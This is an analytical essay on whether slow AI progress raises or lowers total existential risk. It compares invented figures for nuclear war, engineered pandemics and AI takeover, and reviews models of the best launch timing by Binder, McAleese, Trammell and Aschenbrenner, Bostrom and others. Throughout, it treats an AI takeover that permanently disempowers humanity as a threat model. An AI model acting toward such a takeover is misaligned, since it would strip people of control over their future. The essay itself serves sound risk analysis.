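The following figures are invented to show how one danger can rank first by deaths and another by permanent loss. They cover 30 years in a world of 8 billion people where AI progress is slow. Permanent loss includes extinction, collapse without recovery, and irreversible human disempowerment.

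| Danger | Chance in 30 years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Chance that the loss is then permanent | Overall chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 6% | 1 billion | 60 million | 1% | 0.06% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 500 million | 15 million | 0.5% | 0.015% |
| AI takeover | 0.5% | 4 billion | 20 million | 90% | 0.45% |

Nuclear war has three times the expected deaths of an AI takeover because it is twelve times as likely and would kill a quarter as many people. But an AI takeover has 7.5 times the chance of permanent loss, because survivors of a war would usually rebuild, while survivors of a takeover would usually stay powerless.

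The ranking by expected deaths depends mainly on the speed of AI progress. If faster progress raised the chance of a takeover above 1.5%, expected deaths from AI would exceed those from nuclear war. The ranking also depends on how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. If there were too little soot to cause much famine and the war killed 300 million people, expected deaths from nuclear war would fall to 18 million, slightly below those from AI.

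The ranking by permanent loss depends on recovery. Nuclear war would rank above AI if more than 7.5% of nuclear wars led to a permanent loss. Someone as pessimistic about rebuilding as Rodriguez is optimistic could easily believe that. The ranking would also reverse if fewer than 12% of AI takeovers were permanent. Whether disempowerment counts matters less. If only extinction counted for AI, Greenblatt's 25% estimate would put AI's total at 0.125%, still about twice the figure for nuclear war.

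To decide which danger is worse overall, someone has to say how many deaths a permanent loss is equivalent to, beyond the deaths it causes directly. Call this number V. The two dangers are equally bad when

60 million + 0.0006 × V = 20 million + 0.0045 × V

which gives a V of about 10 billion, slightly more than the number of people now alive. Someone who counts only harms to living people would probably put V below that and worry more about nuclear war, unless they thought that life under AI rule would be dreadful for the survivors. For Parfit, V would be in the trillions, and AI would be far worse.

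## Whether slower AI raises or lowers total risk

Slower AI progress gives researchers longer to make AI safe but leaves the world exposed to other dangers for longer. Several authors have built simple models of this trade-off and reached different conclusions, mostly because they count different losses and make different guesses about how fast safety research works.

### When waiting stops paying

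Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder with a minimalist model published in 2021. In it, humanity's only decision is when to switch on a superintelligent AI, which then either causes human extinction or ends all other existential risk.

Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the background hazard per year, and r the chance that the AI causes extinction if people launch it now. Safety research shrinks r by a fraction k of its value every year. The chance of getting through t years of waiting is e^(−λt), so

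chance of success = e^(−λt) × (1 − r)

Waiting one more year lowers r by about k × r. It also carries a chance λ of losing a future that would otherwise have gone well with probability 1 − r. The gain and the loss are equal when

k × r = λ × (1 − r)

which gives

r = λ / (λ + k)

To minimize total risk, humanity should delay launching AI until another year of waiting would add as much risk from other catastrophes as it removes from AI. If safety research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year and the background hazard, meaning the chance of another catastrophe, is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk falls to about 1%. If the background hazard is 1% a year, it should launch at about 9%. Starting from an AI risk of 25%, the best waits are about 32 years in the first case and 10 years in the second.

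| Wait | Chance of success if λ is 0.1% | Chance of success if λ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 10 years | 90% | 82% |
| 32 years | 96% | 72% |
| 100 years | 90% | 37% |

A delay would have to last nearly 290 years to be worse than launching at once under the lower hazard, but only 27 years under the higher one. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI come to about 0.09% a year, which is close to the lower hazard. A hazard of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of existential catastrophe per century from dangers other than AI, far above both his estimates and the forecasting tournament's.

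λ is easy to overestimate in this formula because it should include only nuclear wars that end humanity's prospects for good. The chance of any nuclear war may be a few tenths of a percent a year. If it is 0.3% and one such war in a hundred ends humanity's prospects, nuclear war adds only 0.003% a year to λ.

The speed of safety research matters as much as the background hazard. If AI risk starts at 25% and the background hazard, λ, is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 32 years when safety research reduces AI risk at a rate, k, of 10% a year, and about 100 years when k is 1%. If k is zero, waiting only adds background risk, and 50 years of it would lower the chance of success from 75% to 71%. Slow AI progress might make k small, because researchers can't test their methods on systems that nobody has built.

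The formula also shows how a government could rationally take a risk that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a government believes a rival has a 1% chance of destroying it each year. If it cares only about its own survival, it will launch when the AI risk falls to 9%, even though humanity would be better off if it waited until the risk fell to 1%. Better estimates of the danger wouldn't fix this coordination failure.

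### Gains and losses from one year's delay

McAleese compares the risk that a year of delay adds with the risk it removes. He guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, eliminating the risk would take 50 years.

He weighs this yearly gain against Ord's figures for the risks from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural dangers. Together these state risks add only about 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the gain. If they were the only other dangers, he thinks humanity could wait a thousand years for advanced AI without much harm.

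The dangers of other new technologies are a better reason to develop AI quickly. Ord's risk estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen human-made dangers and other human-made dangers combine to about 8% over a century. McAleese treats these as transition risks, which people would have to survive without an aligned AI's help if AI arrived after the other technologies.

But by his own numbers, waiting lowers total risk even when these dangers are included. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, or a twelfth of the one point a year that safety research takes off the risk from AI. Over 50 years of delay, the risk from AI would fall by 50 points, while the other risks would add about four.

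That conclusion depends on McAleese's guess about how much a year of safety research lowers AI risk. He argues that the guess only needs to be within a factor of ten of the truth, because the risks he compares differ by much more than that. This is true when AI is compared with asteroids or nuclear war, but not when it is compared with new technologies. If a year of research lowered AI risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, delay would leave total risk about the same.

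The gain would probably also shrink as researchers solved the easier problems. If research cuts a 50% risk by a tenth each year, it removes nearly five percentage points in the first year but less than 0.09 points a year after about 40 years. After that, each year of delay would add more risk than it removed. A delay of a few decades therefore looks much easier to defend than one of several centuries.

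Other technologies would keep advancing during a delay, which could raise or lower the risk from AI. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", in which computer chips keep getting cheaper while AI stands still. Many more groups could then afford to build a dangerous system once someone worked out how, and small groups might have no safety staff. In the worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer, which would make AI a black ball of the "easy nukes" kind. A long delay might also give people time to raise human intelligence through genetic engineering. McAleese thinks this would probably help safety research more than it helped AI research, though he isn't confident of it.

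### Why faster progress can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's chance of long-term survival, even when it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance of surviving for all future time is

e^(−total hazard)

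where the total hazard is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years. Unless progress stops, the world passes through every level of technology once. Each level therefore contributes its yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years people spend there, and moving faster reduces the number of years.

Suppose that humanity must pass through a period of technological development that takes 100 years at the present pace, with a hazard of 0.5% a year whatever the pace. The total hazard is 0.5, so the chance of getting through is about 61%. At twice the speed it is 78%, and at half the speed it is 37%. People living through the faster version might well think it was a mistake, because they would reach the dangerous technologies sooner and wouldn't notice the years of danger that their descendants avoided.

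Faster progress lowers total risk only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, the cumulative hazard is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any ordinary speed. Stopping progress at a dangerous level has the same result, because the yearly risk never falls. Going backwards wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

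They also offer a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, extra spending money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more income for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky product. The hazard first rises as new technologies arrive and then falls as people spend more to control them. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed the same path as countries grew richer.

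The argument from wealth assumes that governments balance safety and consumption sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other researchers think actual policy is far from sensible. Rich countries have spent disappointingly little on pandemic defences since Covid-19, which supports those researchers' view.

For a slow-AI world, the more important limit is that the result applies to speeding up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how it can fail otherwise. Suppose the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster progress is fatal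 in this example because safety doesn't improve any faster to match it.

The theorem is about slowing technology in general, so it doesn't settle what happens when AI is slow and other technology keeps advancing. Holding AI back could leave people with the means to design pathogens and no good way to detect them, if AI would mainly have supplied defences. But if AI would mainly have helped attackers, or would have been dangerous in itself, people would be safer while vaccines and air filters caught up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more against pandemics than changing the speed of all research.

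Part of the model's result might still apply. If AI came to do much of the world's research, slower AI would slow progress in almost everything else, and humanity could spend longer at a dangerous level of technology. But the effect would be weaker than in the model, because people would still make discoveries without AI.

Their argument is weaker for transition risk, which is how most people think of the danger from superintelligent AI. Suppose that the yearly hazard from developing a technology depends on the speed of development raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total by

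2^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on total risk. The economist Charles Jones has compared this case to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the risk of each pull. Doubling the speed doubles the total risk if ζ is 2 and lowers it by 29% if ζ is a half. An AI race in which companies skip safety tests to keep up would have a ζ above 1.

Good policy widens the range of cases in which speed is safer. Wastewater monitoring, for example, protects against every laboratory accident that happens while it is running, so the same spending covers more experiments if they happen at the same time. Protective suits don't have this advantage, because each laboratory needs its own. Much of the benefit Trammell and Aschenbrenner see in growth comes from reaching strict regulation sooner, and they say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies.

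### Counting the people alive now

These models cover only the survival of humanity. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts the lives of people who already exist, which makes waiting look much worse. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient could die in surgery, but will die of the disease without it.

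His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

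(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% threshold comes only from this model, which leaves out the option of making AI safer first. It also depends on the extremely long lives Bostrom expects. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

His next model, in which people choose when to launch, closely resembles Binder's. The main difference is the hazard while waiting. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year, 25 times Binder's lower figure for humanity. The table shows the results of Binder's formula for all three hazards, assuming that safety research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year.

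| What counts as the loss while waiting | Hazard per year | AI risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, low estimate | 0.1% | 1% | 32 years |
| Existential catastrophe, high estimate | 1% | 9% | 10 years |
| Death of the average person alive today | 2.5% | 20% | 2 years |

Bostrom's own calculation supports a slightly longer wait. With the same speed of safety research, the best choice is to launch at once if the initial risk is 5%, wait about eight months if it is 20%, and wait a little over nine years if it is 50%. Much of the disagreement between him and those who want a long delay is therefore about whether to count deaths from ordinary causes, rather than how dangerous AI is.

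People of different ages would want different launch dates. Someone with ten years left has about a 10% chance of dying each year. Under the formula, that person would accept a 50% risk from AI, while someone with 60 years left would wait until the risk fell to about 14%. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, so giving them extra weight would favour an earlier launch.

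He tries several changes that make people more cautious. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so one version assumes that extra years matter less to people who already have many. It also assumes that people care more about the near future, and that life after a successful launch is twice as good. With a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 10% a year, people still launch when the risk is about 21%. If safety improves by 50% a year, they wait until the risk is about 4%.

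### When a delay is most useful

Bostrom also thinks a year of delay improves safety more at some times than others. Before advanced AI exists, researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once they have a finished system, they can test it before releasing it widely, and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. From then on, he expects safety to improve very fast for a few months, quite fast for about another year, and then more slowly.

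In one of his scenarios, a pause of 1.3 years at this stage would cut the risk almost in half. He assumes that risk falls by only 5% a year before advanced AI exists, so the same reduction would take about 13 years then. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing before using it fully.

If he is right, a slow-AI world gets its extra time at the wrong stage. But the rates are unmeasured assumptions. A company with a finished system would also be under great pressure to release it, so a pause planned for that moment might never happen. Slow technical progress provides extra time even if nobody chooses to hold back.

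*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains how a late pause can fail even if research goes well. Its model sets a limit on the monthly hazard and requires the pause to end before the developer loses its lead over its rivals. The pause has to start before the hazard passes the limit, because it can't undo an earlier violation. It must also last long enough to keep the hazard under the limit after development resumes. For example, if the later hazard would otherwise reach twice the limit, and each month of research cuts it by about 10%, the pause must last about seven months, which is too long for a developer with a six-month lead.

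Medical progress could make long delays less harmful to people alive today, because fewer of them would die waiting if scientists found a way to slow ageing without advanced AI. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50% starting risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if advanced AI is several decades away.

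### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom had previously argued that preventing extinction should come before almost everything else, so his paper surprised people who knew him for that view. Haggstrom's first objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the paper counts only people who already exist, which leaves out the future generations he cares about. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and says he left it for later work. Haggstrom replies that an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly if he believes a disaster could come before the second paper.

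How much this omission matters depends on how strongly people care about humanity's survival. Suppose that the average person values it as much as W extra years of their own life, and that humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. The simplest model's condition becomes

(1 − x) × (1,400 + W) > 40 + W

A mild concern for the future barely changes the highest acceptable risk, which falls from 97% to 94% if W is 40 years. A strong concern overturns the finding that a very high risk is acceptable, because the highest acceptable risk falls to 57% if W is 1,000 years and to 12% if W is 10,000 years.

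Haggstrom's second objection is that Bostrom mostly counts years of good life and ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because people would want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and hurry for their elderly parents'.

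Haggstrom objects most strongly to the lack of consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but most of humanity would have no say in whether a company launched superintelligence. He thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's people should agree before a launch. He finds no mention of consent in the paper and calls this a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". He also fears that politicians or the heads of AI companies might treat the paper's calculation as a guide to policy.

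Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar complaints when Bostrom posted it online. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. If a medieval king's alchemist had offered an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone, the king should have accepted it under the paper's simplest model, and probably nobody alive today would have been born.

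Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend this way of counting as correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

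Bostrom's paper is limited in what it can show about total risk, because its calculation would treat a war that killed all but a few thousand people as almost the same loss as extinction, even if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation. He cites his own earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. But the paper does identify a harm from delay that the other models leave out. If the wait lasted 50 years, most people now alive would die before the benefits arrived.

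### Would aligned AI end the other dangers?

Binder and McAleese both assume that an aligned superintelligence would end background risk, and Bostrom expects it to remove or reduce many of the other threats. But the users of an aligned AI might want to win a war, and an AI that followed their orders perfectly could make them more dangerous.

Governments might use AI unwisely. A president could ask it for advice on avoiding a nuclear war and then ignore the answer, as governments often ignore their experts. Or a government might ask AI to design thousands of new organisms for medicine and farming, and release one with a danger that neither the officials nor the AI had foreseen. Even very good advice doesn't prevent collective errors caused by conflicting interests, so twenty countries with excellent advisers could still all choose to pollute.

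Rival governments might also fight over the AI itself. If one was a few months from a system that could disarm its enemies, the others would have a reason to attack first. Bostrom lists a major war among the things AI systems could trigger even before they reached full human ability. Faster AI progress could therefore bring forward a major war, which is one of the dangers it was supposed to remove.

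McAleese mentions one way around this, in which the first aligned superintelligence becomes powerful enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. It might also be able to prevent wars and engineered pandemics. But whoever controlled such a system could also prevent every rebellion, so ending background risk this way might lead to permanent misrule.

Binder's formula can allow for partial success. Suppose that aligned AI removes only a share s of the background hazard. The rest remains whether people launch early or late, so it is not a cost of waiting. Only the part that AI would remove counts, and the level at which to launch becomes

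r = sλ / (sλ + k)

| Share of background risk that AI removes | Best wait if λ is 0.1% | Best wait if λ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32 years | 10 years |
| Half | 39 years | 17 years |
| A tenth | 55 years | 32 years |
| None | As long as safety keeps improving | As long as safety keeps improving |

These waits again assume an AI risk that starts at 25% and falls by 10% a year. Doubt about what aligned AI could achieve is therefore a reason to wait longer. The case for waiting would be even stronger if aligned AI made the other dangers worse. It would also be stronger if governments learned to cooperate in the meantime, because they would then be more likely to use the AI well.

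The optimistic assumption has some merit for pathogens, because AI could help with them without making people wise. It might design cheap vaccines within days, or sensors that detect any new virus. It seems much less likely to solve conflicts between governments, since those often arise between people who understand each other well.

### Is the danger temporary?

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for the idea that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Parfit and Ord have expressed similar views. According to a *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's work on the EA Forum, the idea requires the dangerous period to last less than 50 centuries and the risk afterwards to be below 1% per century.

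The value of getting safely through this century depends on how low the risk is afterwards. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 6,900 years, compared with only about 660 years at 10%. If the risk stayed at 10% per century, removing all of it for one century would add only one century to humanity's expected future, much less than people often suppose.

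Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that the reasons for expecting such a fall in risk are too weak, unless they appeal to AI. This is hard to dismiss, because people will probably invent more dangerous technologies after the present ones, and future leaders may be as careless as past ones. A treaty or a good defence against pandemics could lower the risk for a while, but a later invention could raise it again.

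Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to explain, without relying on AI, why growing wealth could reduce risk. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought that an earlier version of their model relied mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since changed the model and believe it now withstands Thorstad's criticism. It still shows only that risk would fall if governments responded sensibly to growing wealth.

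Thorstad's doubt can support either side of the argument about slow AI. If aligned AI is the only realistic way to end the dangerous period, a world without it stays in danger. At Ord's estimate of 9% per century for risks other than AI, humanity would have about a 39% chance of surviving another thousand years. But if AI wouldn't end the danger either, there is less reason to hurry towards it, since the background risk would be much the same afterwards.

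Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines the version of the idea in which aligned AI ends the danger. It lists the view's premises, including that risk is high now, that AI could greatly reduce it, and that the long future would be good. It calls these premises controversial and assigns a low probability to all of them being true. That low probability is weaker evidence about whether delaying AI raises or lowers risk than it seems, because some of the premises are moral. Someone could doubt that the distant future will be good for animals, for example, and still think that AI would prevent pandemics.

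### Why the reason for slowness matters

All of these calculations treat the length of the delay, the background hazard and the speed of safety research as independent, but whatever slows AI down will often also change the hazard and the speed of research. The figures below are invented to show how much this could matter. Each row assumes a 30-year delay and an initial AI risk of 25%, so launching at once would have a 75% chance of success.

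| Reason for the delay | Background hazard per year | Yearly fall in AI risk | Chance of success after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | 0.05% | 10% | 97% |
| Technical obstacle | 0.1% | 5% | 92% |
| War | 0.5% | 1% | 70% |

A coordinated slowdown could raise confidence in governments' ability to cooperate, and so lower estimates of the background hazard. Suppose someone thinks governments are equally likely to be good or bad at cooperating, and that good cooperators have a 40% chance of agreeing to slow AI, while bad ones have a 10% chance. If governments then reach an agreement, the probability that they are good cooperators rises from 50% to 80%. If the background hazard is 0.05% a year under good cooperators and 0.15% under bad ones, the estimated average hazard falls from 0.1% to 0.07% a year.

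An agreement to slow AI might not be strong evidence that governments can control other dangers. Training the most advanced AI takes many specialised chips, which makes it easier to monitor than a small biology laboratory. Governments could therefore succeed in slowing AI and still fail to control pathogens.

Total risk also depends on how people slow AI down. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome way is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new authorities to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up, but it would probably last only months and would provide little evidence about whether governments can cooperate.

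A government ban could last longer. But if it exempted national security, it might move AI research into the armed forces, where there would be less public oversight. An international ban with good inspections would avoid some of these problems, but Bostrom worries that it might never end, or that its enforcement system could become oppressive. A ban with poor inspections would leave AI development to the countries least willing to cooperate, which could raise the background risk despite the treaty.

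A war would instead lower trust between governments, since those that have just fought are less likely to share samples of a new virus or agree to remove warheads. McAleese points out that hostility would also encourage countries to compete over technology, which could make AI more dangerous when progress resumed. Like everyone else, safety researchers would lose chips and colleagues. In the table, a wartime delay lasts as long as the others but leaves humanity worse off than no delay.

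The effect of a technical obstacle on safety research is uncertain. Researchers would have more time, but if overcoming the obstacle took a completely new kind of AI, much of their work on the old kind might be useless. A delay would help them more if the systems they studied resembled the ones that eventually became dangerous.
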